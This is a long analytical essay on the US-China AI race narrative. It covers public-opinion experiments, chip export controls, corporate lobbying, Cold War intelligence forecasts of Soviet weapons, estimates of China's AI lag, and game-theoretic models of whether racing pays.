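Most of these differences are too small to mean much. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports one clear effect: the message about war reduced agreement with military investment by 27 percent. That figure is the drop in the average score on a scale from −2 to 2. The share who agreed fell by only about three percentage points, while the share who disagreed rose from 14 to 20 percent.

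Even this effect may be partly luck, because Zhang and Dafoe tested three messages on two questions, and one of six comparisons can easily look significant by chance. The message that quoted Hawking contained the same warning about war, word for word, but did not reduce support for military investment.

The nationalist message, the most interesting one for the dispute over the nuclear metaphor, compared China's programme to the Manhattan Project. Support for military AI was no higher among the people who read it. This counts against both Allison's and Roper's view that Americans need to be alarmed before they will act and the critics' fear that such comparisons easily push people toward an arms race.

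Zhang and Dafoe's experiment measured the effect of different arguments about an arms race, but it could not test the effect of calling the competition a race, because the control group also read that an arms race was beginning. If the phrase alone had raised support for military AI, it would have done so equally in all four groups, and comparing them would not have revealed it. A better test would give one group the same facts about Chinese and US spending without mentioning a race. Participants also answered immediately after reading a few sentences, whereas officials have heard the argument for years.

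Support for military investment was almost unrelated to support for cooperation (correlation −0.05). Many Americans wanted both, so even people who had just read about an arms race did not necessarily see it as zero-sum.

#### An experiment on legislators

*In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes a later experiment. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff invited about 7,300 state legislators in the United States to an online seminar about AI, sending each legislator one of six emails at random. Some emails told a story about growing competition between the United States and China. Others told the story of Robert Williams, whom police had wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software.

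Legislators who received a story were 30 percent more likely to click on a link, register or attend than those who received only a description of the organisation that sent the email. But emails about competition did no better than emails about ethics, among either Democrats or Republicans. This supports Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's view that other ways of describing AI could motivate people as well as race language did.

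The result may not carry over to Washington. State legislators don't run the armed forces or control exports, and clicking on a link commits them to nothing. Samm Sacks's remark that the word "China" can get anything done was about people who write national budgets.

#### What polls add

Americans have come to believe that China is ahead. In the 2019 survey, 53 percent of those asked about China rated its AI research above average or the best in the world, while 46 percent of those asked about the United States rated US research that highly. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that three times as many Americans named China as the more advanced country as named the United States, though many were unsure. The two surveys used different questions, and the change may be due as much to Chinese products such as DeepSeek's as to anything politicians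 said.

RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72 percent of respondents rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10. People who knew more about AI cared more about leading in it, but they were no more or less worried about China leading. RAND concluded that this worry came from broader attitudes to China. If so, hostility to China may make people both receptive to race language and supportive of tough policies, without the language causing the support.

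Believing in a race also does not commit people to deregulation. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) found that in April 2026 most American voters preferred stricter rules for AI even if China might take the lead. Earlier polling reported by TIME found that a large majority in both parties was sceptical of racing ahead without rules.

### What prompted China's 2017 plan

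Researchers can't randomly assign governments to hear race talk, so evidence of its effect on their decisions has to come from timing and documents. If race talk caused a policy, memos should show officials changing their minds after hearing it. If it only justified the policy, the policy should appear in drafts or promises that predate the race talk and give other reasons. If the two had a common cause, both should follow the same event, and governments that heard little race talk should have responded to that event in much the same way.

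American officials often cited China's plan of July 2017 as the beginning of the race. John Kerry traced the plan to AlphaGo's victory over Ke Jie in late May 2017, but the State Council could hardly have written a plan for factories, hospitals, courts and defence in the eight weeks that followed. AlphaGo's defeat of Lee Sedol in March 2016, which Allison called China's Sputnik moment, fits the timing much better. Either match could have prompted the government to act without any talk of a race, because a machine had done something that many experts had thought was years away.

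American documents may also have influenced Chinese policy. In October 2016 the White House published two reports on AI, which dealt largely with research, regulation and jobs. In China's AI plan, the State Council noted that the major developed countries were making AI a national strategy and issuing plans for it. It was evidently watching other governments, and it saw competition in documents that mostly did not describe a contest with China. Chinese officers may have paid more attention to Robert Work than to these reports, because he was already talking about machines that could outpace human decisions in war.

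China also had a motive independent of American rhetoric. *China Thinks It Has Found a Way To Surpass the U.S. Military* (Kenlan 2020) quotes the plan as calling AI a "historic opportunity" for "leapfrog development". A country that is behind in an established technology has a better chance of catching up in a new one, whether or not its rival declares a race. The most likely explanation is that rapid progress in deep learning led both governments to write plans. Drafts from 2016 could show whether Chinese officials began work before or after the American reports appeared, and which foreign events they cited to each other.

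### The chip controls of October 2022

The Biden administration's restrictions on advanced chips are the most consequential American policy that critics connect with the race. The Commerce Department justified them by saying that China could use advanced chips and supercomputers to develop weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, to speed up military decisions, and to abuse its own citizens. Three weeks before the restrictions, Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had said that the United States should keep as large a lead as possible in certain technologies, rather than stay only a few generations ahead as it had before.

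Sullivan's speech came before the controls but is unlikely to have caused them. Such rules take months to write, so the speech probably explained a decision the administration had largely made. The NSCAI's 2021 report, which recommended tighter controls on chipmaking machines, is a more plausible influence. Transformer, citing WIRED, traces the main work on the 2022 rules to people who had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office, including Tarun Chhabra, Ben Buchanan and Jason Matheny. Matheny had also worked at the NSCAI.

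If this account is right, officials already believed in a competition with China when they joined the government and did not need speeches to persuade them. The phrase "arms race" may have mattered even less, since the centre where they had worked warned in 2020 that the arms race narrative "obscures more than it reveals". Some of its staff still went on to design one of the most competitive policies of the period.

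Fear that China would build AGI first explains the later controls better than the first ones. According to Transformer, that fear took hold among senior officials mainly after the release of ChatGPT, a month after the first controls. The United States had also begun cutting the Chinese company Huawei off from American technology in 2019, mainly out of concern about telephone networks. This suggests that a wider rivalry over technology contributed to both the race talk and the controls. Knowing whether the Commerce Department had drafted similar rules before the NSCAI reported would help show whether the commission's words made a difference.

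### The Manhattan Project proposal and the 2025 plan

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission made the most direct use of the nuclear comparison in November 2024, when it called for a Manhattan Project for AGI. If race language easily became policy, the government should have adopted something close to this recommendation. The next administration kept the race language but pursued a different policy.

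The Trump administration titled its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. Scott's *Beyond the Space Race* says the plan contains more than 90 federal actions, and objects that it treats innovation as a contest that one country must win. Yet the plan was mainly about getting American AI into wide use by speeding up data centre construction, removing regulations and having the government buy more AI. Officials disagreed about whether AGI was near. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea that it was imminent "a distraction", Transformer reports. In November 2025 President Trump compared a new programme to the Manhattan Project, but its purpose was to use AI in scientific research.

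Officials also used race language to argue for opposite policies on chips. Under President Biden, they argued that the United States had to keep its best chips from China to win. Under President Trump, David Sacks argued that winning meant having the world run on American technology, and that it was better for Chinese AI to depend on American chips than for China to learn to make its own. Since race language could support both selling chips and withholding them, something else must have decided the policy. Race language may still have persuaded people that the choice was urgent.

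In one case the justification clearly came after the decision. David Sacks used DeepSeek's R1 model to defend Trump's revocation of Biden's executive order on AI. But in July 2024, before R1 was released, Republicans had already promised in their platform to repeal the order, which they said hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas.

### How companies used the China argument

Technology companies promoted the race with China throughout this period. In January 2025, the day after attending Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI bought a full-page advertisement in the *Washington Post* telling the new president that "America Must Win the AI War". Scale AI sells to the Pentagon and won a $249 million deal in 2022. The American Edge Project, a group that Meta funds, ran advertisements about the race in 2025 and argued that differing state laws would help China get ahead. A political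 fund backed by Greg Brockman of OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz raised more than $100 million to support candidates who favoured the industry's agenda.

OpenAI's advice to the government on the 2025 plan is the clearest example in Transformer's account. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used the rivalry to support every proposal, including more data centres, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules for training data. It would have gained from all of these even if China had no AI industry. The rivalry was probably a justification for what OpenAI already wanted, though the people who made the argument may have believed it.

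Stone (2024), in *International AI Narratives Research*, studied 300,000 words of talk about AI from Europe, Britain and the United States. Industry speakers used the image of a race very consistently, while academics and campaigners kept switching between images. This could help explain why the race frame lasted despite years of criticism, since the critics never agreed on a replacement.

It is harder to say whether the argument changed policy. The 2025 plan included several things that OpenAI had asked for, but companies had other ways to get them. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund, and several of the president's advisers came from technology firms or their investors. When a company gives money, has former colleagues in the White House and warns about China, a favourable decision does not show which mattered. Companies also used the race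 to ask for different things. Anthropic wanted tighter controls on chip exports, while Nvidia called the controls "misguided" and said America would win by sharing its technology, so the argument could not have succeeded for both, however powerful it was.

The China argument has also failed. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, although Ted Cruz and other supporters had presented the ban as a way to beat China. Samm Sacks exaggerated when she said that the word "China" could get anything done. Drafts of the 2025 plan from before and after the companies submitted their advice would be much better evidence of influence than the resemblance between the two documents.

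Transformer's reporting also calls for some caution. Its author was writing a paper on the subject with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a leading critic of the race narrative. The article discloses that the publication's main funder had also supported CSET and RAND, two of the organisations in the story.

### How China responded

The claim that race language is self-fulfilling can be true only if China reacted to American words. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, argues that it did. Chinese leaders who believed American companies' warnings about falling behind would have good reason to do whatever it took to catch up, or to stop the leader by cutting off its supply of chips. Werner fears that this could lead to an attack on Taiwan, which makes most of the best chips.

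The examples in the essay show China reacting to American policies more than to American rhetoric. The best evidence of one government's action provoking another's is China's restrictions on exports of gallium and germanium, two materials used in making chips, which closely matched the American controls that prompted them. In May 2024 China announced a $47.5 billion fund for its chip industry. This was its third such round of investment in a decade, so the policy predated the controls and most of the race talk, although the controls may have made the third round larger.

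Chinese experts do notice the language. In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, written before a planned visit by Trump to China, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University wrote that talk of "winning the AI race" now dominated many policy discussions in the United States. Xiao also mentioned export controls as part of Washington's shift toward strategic competition, and called for cooperation on safety rather than for a Chinese effort to win. The participant in Shanghai who told Samm Sacks that the 2025 plan made it harder to argue for guardrails was also describing an effect on debate, not spending.

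Chinese readers have usually encountered American race language and American policies together, so their effects are hard to separate. The most helpful cases would be those in which the two conflicted, such as when an administration that was promising to win the race allowed the sale of H200 chips to China. If Chinese spending rose after hostile speeches even while American controls were loosening, the critics' argument would be much stronger. Internal Chinese memos that gave American speeches as a reason to spend more would be even better evidence, but the Chinese government is unlikely to release them soon. Historians had to wait decades to read most of the American estimates behind the missile gap.

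## Whether rivals are usually overestimated, and whether China was

In the episodes Belfield chose, American officials overestimated a rival. To use those episodes as a guide to AI, a reader also needs to know how often officials underestimated rivals, and whether claims about China's progress have turned out too high or too low.

### Two objections from readers

Both objections appeared in the comments under Belfield's essay. The researcher Stefan Schubert pointed out that its two main stories support the same view. *Are you really in a race?* mentions errors in the other direction, such as the American belief that the Soviet Union would need a decade to build an atomic bomb, but only in passing, and they don't affect its three lessons. Schubert thought such cases were some evidence that people have no general bias toward overestimating their enemies, and suggested surveying all the relevant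 cases.

Belfield agreed that the essay was inadequate evidence of a general pattern. It never defined the set of cases it drew from, and it relied mostly on two books. It was meant to give a machine learning researcher who knew little history a memorable warning, so that someone in a future crisis would stop and ask, "wait am I in an Ellsberg situation?" For that purpose, it is enough that such mistakes sometimes happen. This is a fair reply, but it means that the two stories are only a good reason to check whether a rival is racing, not to expect that it isn't.

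Christian Ruhl, later Belfield's co-author, raised the problem of hindsight. Readers today know that Germany had no serious bomb programme, but the physicists of 1939 did not, and after Sputnik the Soviet Union seemed about to dominate in rockets. Ruhl argued that a government this uncertain should weigh the possible outcomes rather than default to scepticism. In 1942, one possible outcome was that a murderous dictatorship would get the bomb first. On this view the Manhattan Project was a form of insurance, and the lack of a serious German programme did not make it a waste of money.

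Belfield accepted that the early decisions were defensible, but replied that the building continued after accurate information arrived in 1944 and 1961, so the charge of hindsight does not apply to the later decisions.

The comparison with insurance also has a weakness, since buying a policy does not make a fire more likely. In *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, Raymond Garthoff, a former CIA analyst, writes that his colleagues leaned toward the worst plausible case because an underestimate could bring defeat, while an overestimate would only mean too much insurance. They almost never considered that Soviet programmes might partly be a response to American ones.

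Belfield suspected that overestimates were more common, because fear pushes estimates up and the armed forces and their suppliers get more money when the threat looks large. But Belfield called the question open and hoped someone would study it. Soviet leaders made such errors too. In the 1970s they believed that the United States was ahead in genetics and would cheat on the new treaty banning biological weapons. Nixon had already closed the American programme, but partly because of this belief, the Soviets cheated on the treaty themselves and ran the largest biological weapons programme in history.

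### The Soviet bomb of 1949

After Japan's surrender in 1945, American predictions of the first Soviet atomic bomb ranged from two years to 20 years to never, according to Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?*. Leslie Groves said 20 years because he doubted Soviet industry could support the work. President Truman said never, according to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*.

Intelligence analysts were less complacent but still expected the Soviet bomb later than it came. According to *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005), in October 1946 they expected it between 1950 and 1953, and by July 1948 they thought mid-1953 the most probable date. The *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* gave mid-1950 as the earliest date at which a Soviet bomb was "remotely possible". The CIA repeated these dates on 24 August 1949, and the Soviet Union tested its first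 bomb five days later.

The analysts had relied too heavily on one bottleneck, uranium. The United States had a near-monopoly on high-grade ore, which was at least 50 percent uranium, while Soviet ore often contained only 1 or 2 percent. Western governments had also restricted exports of uranium-processing equipment. The analysts assumed that these restrictions were working, which is probably why they pushed their forecasts back in 1947 and 1948.

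The analysts also had evidence that the Soviet programme was large. A chemical works at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, was sending 30 tons of very pure calcium to the Soviet Union every month, while the United States produced only 3 to 5 tons a year. Chemists could use pure calcium to separate uranium metal from its ore, and there was no other use for so much of it. The analysts calculated that the shipments were enough to make as much as 60 tons of uranium metal a month, but concluded that the Soviet Union did not have enough ore for such a programme. Their ore figures came from pre-war geological surveys, and by 1946 Soviet miners were already working deposits in the Urals that the surveys had missed.

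They also wrongly assumed, from American experience, that Soviet scientists would need about as long for each step as the Manhattan Project had. But Soviet scientists had help from spies, captured Germans and published American reports, and they knew that a bomb would work. The Soviet hydrogen bomb came as a similar shock. The Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear weapon in August 1953, nine months after the first American test, according to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*.

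### Wohlstetter's count of the forecasts

One case from 1949 doesn't show how often analysts guess too low. In the mid-1970s Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist who had worked at RAND, tried to find out by counting. He was disputing a belief, then common among arms control supporters, that American officials regularly exaggerated Soviet forces and so drove the arms race themselves. He published his results in a 1976 essay, *Racing Forward? Or Ambling Back?*, which Zarate and Sokolski reprinted in *Nuclear Heuristics* (2009).

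Wohlstetter collected every long-range forecast he could find in the annual reports that secretaries of defense made to Congress from 1962 to 1972. He chose these because they were precise enough to be proved wrong, because the secretaries used them to justify their budgets, and because the United States could later count the Soviet forces reliably. He found 51 forecasts of land-based missiles, submarine missiles and bombers, most with a low and a high figure, and compared them with what the Soviet Union deployed:

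- The low figure was never above the actual number.
- The midpoint was above it twice.
- The high figure reached it nine times.

If the forecasts had been unbiased, the midpoint should have been too high about half the time.

Some analysts accepted that the forecasts had been low but replied that they had improved over the decade. Wohlstetter thought the improvement was an illusion, and gave the example of a forecaster who predicts every year that a rival will add 10 missiles, when it always adds 100. In the first year he predicts a total of 10, and the actual total is 100. In the tenth year, with 900 missiles already in place, he predicts 910, and the actual total is 1,000. His accuracy seems to have risen from 10 percent to 91 percent, but he still underestimates each year's addition by 90 missiles.

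The proper test is therefore how well the forecasts predicted new construction. When Wohlstetter left out silos already complete or under way, the forecasts of Soviet ICBMs averaged about a third of the true figure, and they got worse by about eight percentage points a year.

Morton Halperin and Jeremy Stone, two supporters of arms control, said that Wohlstetter was attacking a straw man, since nobody believed that the United States *invariably* overestimated the Soviet threat. Wohlstetter responded by quoting Stone, who had written that the Defense Department "invariably exaggerates the Soviet threat". He added that his figures also counted against the milder claim that officials usually overestimated it.

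Wohlstetter's choice of source could have biased the result. Robert McNamara, the secretary for most of those years, was resisting the armed services' requests for more weapons, so low forecasts suited him. Wohlstetter checked for this by looking at forecasts from the Air Force, which had the opposite interest. They were well above the others in the early 1960s but then came down, and by 1967 the Air Force had accepted the official figures, just as they were becoming badly wrong.

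The intelligence agencies' own estimates, which Garthoff lists, show the same error.

| Date of estimate | Forecast of Soviet ICBM launchers | Actual number |
|---|---|---|
| October 1963 | 400–700 by 1969 | 858 |
| October 1964 | 400–700 by mid-1970 | 1,371 |
| October 1965 | 500–1,000 by mid-1975 | 1,601 |
| October 1966 | 800–1,200 by mid-1976 | 1,601 |

Wohlstetter thought embarrassment over the missile gap partly explained why later forecasts of Soviet missiles were too low. In January 1964 McNamara reminded Congress how far the forecasts of 1959 to 1961 had overshot, and asked members to bear this in mind. He then gave them a forecast for 1967 that proved about 120 silos too low. Officials had also convinced themselves that Soviet leaders wanted only enough missiles to destroy some American cities, and kept believing this after the Soviet Union had started building far more.

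Wohlstetter's count refutes the claim that American officials always, or nearly always, exaggerated. It is weaker evidence that they usually underestimated, because the 51 forecasts were not independent. A small group of officials made them, year after year, about one country's build-up, so one persistent false assumption could have skewed them all.

Wohlstetter also counted weapons without judging their quality, which American analysts overestimated in the 1970s. Many claimed that the Soviet Union could soon destroy about 90 percent of America's land-based missiles by firing as few as 210 of its own. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, concluded in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) that the United States had seriously overestimated Soviet missiles and that the danger never existed. According to Garthoff, the low forecasts of the 1960s left officials alarmed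 when the Soviet force kept growing, and this alarm led to the overestimates of the 1970s, which he calls a second missile gap.

Wohlstetter also argued that American spending on nuclear forces had been falling, and that "race" was therefore the wrong word. Gray (1982), in *Understanding the Arms Race*, partly agreed, writing that the term misled as much as it informed. But he thought ordinary people's belief in a nuclear arms race was "not unreasonable", since each country regarded the other as its main adversary and watched its weapons programmes almost desperately.

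Congressman Les Aspin came closer to the survey Schubert wanted. In *Debate Over U.S. Strategy A Mixed Record*, Aspin (1980) reviewed forecasts of eight Soviet weapons developments, from the first atomic bomb to the more accurate missiles of the 1970s. Some were too high, some were too low, and at least two were about right. He blamed few of the mistakes on missing intelligence and most on ordinary human failings.

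#### Mistaking the rival's aims

Many of these errors varied with the weapons' range and had little to do with general optimism or pessimism. In the late 1950s American analysts overestimated the Soviet weapons that could reach the United States and underestimated those that could reach only Europe and Asia. In February 1960 they expected the Soviet Union to stop at about 250 launchers for medium- and intermediate-range missiles, but it eventually had 709. They had also expected the Soviet medium bomber force to level off at about 700, but by 1960 it was more than twice that size.

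According to Wohlstetter, the analysts underestimated shorter-range missiles by roughly as much as they overestimated ICBMs. They were therefore nearly right about how many missiles the Soviet Union would build, but wrong about where it would aim them. Garthoff calls this error *mirror-imaging*. American planners cared most about weapons that could cross an ocean and assumed that Soviet planners did too, although American bombers and missiles were based close to Soviet borders.

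### Whether a country can fake progress in AI

Missy Cummings, an engineering professor and former Navy fighter pilot, thought AI would make such misjudgements more likely. In an essay for *Policy Roundtable*, a collection edited by Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues, she argued that a country might gain as much from seeming to have advanced AI as from having it. Its rivals could then spend heavily to match abilities that did not, and perhaps could not, exist.

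Some companies had already exaggerated what their AI could do. Start-ups advertised software that scheduled meetings or transcribed speech when people were secretly doing the work. Makers of self-driving cars had spent more than $100 billion, partly because each feared that the others were about to succeed, yet no company could run its cars for long without a safety driver. The technology was also weaker than demonstrations suggested. An image recognition system that recognized a school bus, a scooter and a fire engine in normal positions mistook them for things like a punching bag, a parachute and a bobsled when they were tipped over.

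Cummings argued that AI is harder to judge by looking than warships, which anyone can see when they visit foreign ports. Someone watching an AI demonstration cannot easily tell whether software or a hidden team of people is producing the result. Cummings therefore asked whether China was really overtaking the United States or had only staged some good demonstrations, and wanted governments to learn how to detect false claims.

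The contrast between AI and physical weapons is overstated, since the Soviet Union successfully bluffed about both bombers and missiles. But satellites eventually exposed the missile bluff, and in 2020 there was no obvious equivalent for checking claims about AI.

Since then, companies have made this kind of bluff much harder by releasing their models. Users can now ask a Chinese chatbot a hard question and get a long answer within seconds, too fast for a hidden team of experts to have written it. Several Chinese companies also publish their models' *weights*, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone with enough computing power can run the models privately. An American laboratory can then test them on questions their makers have never seen.

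Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, are less reliable because a developer can train a model on the questions, deliberately or by accident. The model can then score well without being able to do similar work elsewhere. New or secret questions reduce this problem but do not remove it.

Public testing also covers only the models a developer has chosen to release. It can expose a country that is pretending to be ahead, but not one that is hiding a better model, and companies do hold models back, as Anthropic did when it restricted Mythos in 2026. Military systems remain as hard to check as Cummings said, because armies don't let their rivals try them. For general-purpose models, analysts are now less likely to believe in capabilities that don't exist, as they did with bombers in 1955, but they are still as likely to miss a real programme, as they did in 1949.

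### Early claims about China

Two well-known forecasts from 2018 and 2019 predicted that China would catch up with the United States or move ahead. Kai-Fu Lee's *AI Superpowers* argued that researchers had already made the great breakthrough, deep learning, and that AI had moved from an age of discovery to an age of implementation. Lee expected China to do well at implementation because it had more data, fiercer entrepreneurs, plenty of competent engineers and a helpful government. In self-driving vehicles and similar machines, he put the American advantage at 90 to 10 in 2018 and expected the two countries to be level within five years. He did not say what the numbers measured, so no one can score them exactly.

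Lee was wrong to think the age of discovery had ended. Large language models, the next major advance, came mainly from American laboratories and needed enormous numbers of chips, which he had treated as less important than data. He was right that Chinese companies would quickly adopt and improve a method once someone had shown it worked.

Graham Allison's 2019 forecast that the American lead would last about five years is easier to check because it had a date. He was right that the gap would become small, but wrong about who would be ahead, since the most capable models were still American five years later and in December 2026.

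Jeffrey Ding was more sceptical in *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, a March 2018 report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He compared the two countries on chips, data, research and commercial activity, and combined the results into an index of AI potential. China scored 17 out of 100 and the United States 33, with China ahead only in data. The ranking has held up well, and Ding's attention to chips has held up better than Lee's emphasis on data. But the gap in scores did not show how far Chinese models would lag in quality or time, because a country with a much lower score can still follow closely.

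In a July 2022 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Belfield and Ruhl called some warnings of an "AI gap" with China frothy. They wrote that the United States and its allies still dominated chip supply, the most influential AI research and the talent pool, and that more than 85 percent of Chinese PhD students in the United States stayed after graduating. They advised against both complacency and panic.

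Their point about chips was still true in January 2026. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, wrote in *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026) that American companies controlled roughly 70 percent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies around 10 percent. Their point about talent was true but less reassuring than it sounded, because it covered only students who had gone to America. DeepSeek, the Chinese company that surprised Americans most, hired largely from Chinese universities.

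After overestimating a rival, people sometimes went on to underestimate it, as they had after the missile gap. In May 2024 Eric Schmidt, who had made the 2019 argument with Allison, said the United States was probably two or three years ahead of China in AI, which he called an eternity. By December he was saying China had caught up remarkably in six months.

### How far behind China is

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a *reasoning model*, which works through a problem at length before it answers. It did about as well on tests of mathematics and programming as OpenAI's o1, the first version of which OpenAI had shown only four months earlier. DeepSeek also published R1's weights, which OpenAI had not done for o1.

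Other Chinese companies did the same, including Alibaba with its Qwen models and Moonshot AI with Kimi. By December 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese, though they were some months behind the best American models, whose makers did not release the weights. Kahl thought the two countries' best models already differed only marginally for everyday work such as summarising documents, translating or writing routine code.

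The most useful estimate of the gap comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. It combines each model's results on many benchmarks into a single score, then measures how long Chinese models took to match American ones. In January 2026, Epoch put the average delay since 2023 at seven months, with a range of four to 14. Every model that led during that period was American.

This method depends on release dates, so it leaves out models that companies have not released. The true gap is wider than seven months if American companies hold back their best models for longer than Chinese companies do, or if Chinese developers tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

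How much a seven-month lag matters also depends on whether AI speeds up its own development, so people who accept Epoch's figure can still disagree about whether China is close.

On this evidence, people who said that China was about to take the lead overestimated it, and those who thought it was years behind underestimated it. Both errors were smaller than the overestimate of Soviet missiles that led to fears of a missile gap.

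### What chip controls did to Chinese models

DeepSeek built R1 on V3, a model it had trained using about 2,000 of Nvidia's H800 chips. Nvidia had designed the H800 for China, with slower connections between chips, so that it could be sold legally under the American chip controls of October 2022. The United States tightened the controls a year later to ban it. R1 therefore showed what Chinese engineers could do with chips that the first controls had allowed, and it came too early to test the stricter ones. This suggests that the many Americans who took R1 as proof that the first controls had failed were wrong.

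DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was his company's problem and that money never had been. He may have had his own reasons for saying so, but an executive trying to impress investors or his government would more likely have played the problem down.

If American companies have about seven times as much computing power as Chinese ones but lead by only some months, computing power must matter less for following than for leading. The second developer of a new kind of model can skip many of the experiments that failed for the first, and may also learn directly from the first developer's products. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on its models' output. Soviet physicists had similar advantages in the 1940s.

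The controls may do more to limit how widely Chinese companies can offer their models. Companies need chips to run their models for customers as well as to train them, and Kahl notes that American companies can meet this need in ways their Chinese competitors cannot easily match. Such a shortage would barely show in benchmark scores.

The size of these effects is hard to estimate because nobody can observe how China would have done with free access to chips, and because the rules have kept changing. In December 2025, President Trump agreed to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. If Chinese models improve faster after those sales, that will be some evidence that the earlier controls slowed them, although their makers might have improved anyway.

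The CIA's failure to predict the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949 suggests some caution about assuming that rivals are usually overestimated. Its analysts based their estimate of when the Soviets would have a bomb on a real obstacle, the shortage of good uranium ore, and discounted evidence that Soviet engineers were getting around it.

### Whether China has the same goal

Much writing about the race confuses how close China is with what it is trying to do. A country could be seven months behind without trying to build AGI, or three years behind and fully committed to it. Belfield advised finding out whether a rival was sprinting, which cannot be inferred from how far behind it is.

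Kahl argued that the United States and China were in several competitions rather than one race with a single finish line. They were competing over the best models, chips and data centres, whose technology the rest of the world uses, and putting AI into robots, factories, vehicles and weapons. A lead in one does not guarantee a lead in the others. He expected "asymmetric" bipolarity, with American companies ahead in the most advanced services and Chinese companies ahead in cheaper models and in machines. Stanford's listing of the article gives its subtitle as "Neither America Nor China Can Achieve True Tech Dominance".

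Others drew a similar contrast that winter. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes the United States as obsessed with AGI while China competes on several fronts. Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026), published two weeks after Kahl's article, agrees that the biggest models are the wrong target but still sees a race. It argues that power will go to the country that puts AI to work throughout its economy and earns the public's trust, and that China, which has spread AI through factories, ports, power grids and hospitals, may already be years ahead in this. If that is right, Kahl was wrong to expect no clear winner, and American officials have been overestimating China in the race to build the biggest models and underestimating it in the more important race to put AI to work.

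People who expect AI to accelerate its own development would make a different objection to Kahl, which is that his argument assumes the competitions will stay separate. A model good enough to do the work of AI researchers might also design better chips, robots and weapons, and then a lead in models would spread to the other competitions. Kahl's argument fits a world in which AI improves steadily, but it could fail quickly if progress accelerates.

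There is also evidence that some Chinese companies want AGI. Liang has called it DeepSeek's destination, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said his company was aiming beyond AGI at superintelligence. Both executives may want to attract researchers or investors, as American executives do. The Chinese government's plans have put much more weight on using AI in industry and public services. But wide use and the pursuit of AGI support each other, since a company that sells its models widely earns money and experience it can use to build better ones.

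The evidence so far suggests that China's government is not running a Manhattan Project for AGI, but that several Chinese companies would build AGI if they could. Americans who assume that China must want what Silicon Valley wants risk mirror-imaging, as did the analysts who expected Soviet leaders to prioritize intercontinental missiles.

It would also be a mistake to assume that China's priorities will not change. American officials made a similar mistake in the mid-1960s, when they took a small Soviet missile force as a sign that Soviet leaders did not want more missiles.

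## Whether racing pays even if the rival races

If the United States found firm evidence of a Chinese crash programme to build AGI, Belfield's history would no longer count against an American sprint, because China really would be racing. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, has argued that speeding up could still be a mistake. Unlike a missile, which mainly threatens the country it is aimed at, an AI system that its makers cannot control also threatens them.

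People can therefore agree on every fact about China and still disagree about what to do, because they have different games in mind, with different choices for each player or different payoffs for each combination of choices.

### Three games

Each cell in the tables below gives country A's payoff first and country B's second.

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) describes a simple arms race. Building weapons costs a country 1 unit. A country that ends up with more weapons than its rival takes everything the rival has, worth 10.

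| Arms race | B builds | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| A builds | −1, −1 | 9, −10 |
| A holds back | −10, 9 | 0, 0 |

If B builds, A loses 1 by building and 10 by holding back. If B holds back, A gains 9 by building and nothing by holding back. Building is better for A either way, and B faces the same choice, so both build and both end up worse off than if neither had. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*. Trust doesn't help in a single round, since A does best to build even if A is certain that B won't.

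A *stag hunt* is more hopeful. In Rousseau's story, hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but each can catch a rabbit alone. *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race* (Babic and Wong, 2026) compares AI competition to this game. One country's use of a model does not stop another from using it, and both gain by preventing accidents and misunderstandings. In the table, half a stag is worth 4 and a rabbit is worth 2.

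| Stag hunt | B cooperates | B goes alone |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 4, 4 | 0, 2 |
| A goes alone | 2, 0 | 2, 2 |

Going alone is now A's best choice only if it expects B to do the same. With these numbers, A should cooperate if it thinks B is more likely than not to cooperate. But the stag hunt leaves out the main fear of people who want to race. A country that pulled far ahead in AI might gain a great deal of power over its rival, whereas a hunter who catches a rabbit gains no power over the one who goes hungry.

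Grace's third game has the same rules as the arms race, except that if anyone builds AI, there is a 50 percent chance that it destroys everything both countries have.

| Contest that may destroy both | B builds | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| A builds | −6, −6 | −1, −10 |
| A holds back | −10, −1 | 0, 0 |

A country that builds alone has an even chance of gaining 9 or losing 11, which averages −1. A should therefore hold back if B does, but build if B builds. The game has the structure of a stag hunt but requires more trust, because A should hold back only if it is more than 80 percent sure that B will too.

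The chance of disaster determines which game the countries are in. With Grace's payoffs, building is always best if the chance is below 45 percent and never best if it is above 90 percent. In between, each country should do whatever it expects the other to do.

Grace stresses that the payoffs are invented. The median AI researcher in the surveys she cites put the chance of human extinction from AI at 5 to 10 percent, which would make this an ordinary arms race. But her game also counts losing to a rival as exactly as bad as extinction. If extinction is ten times worse, building while the rival holds back is worthwhile only if the chance of disaster is below about 8 percent.

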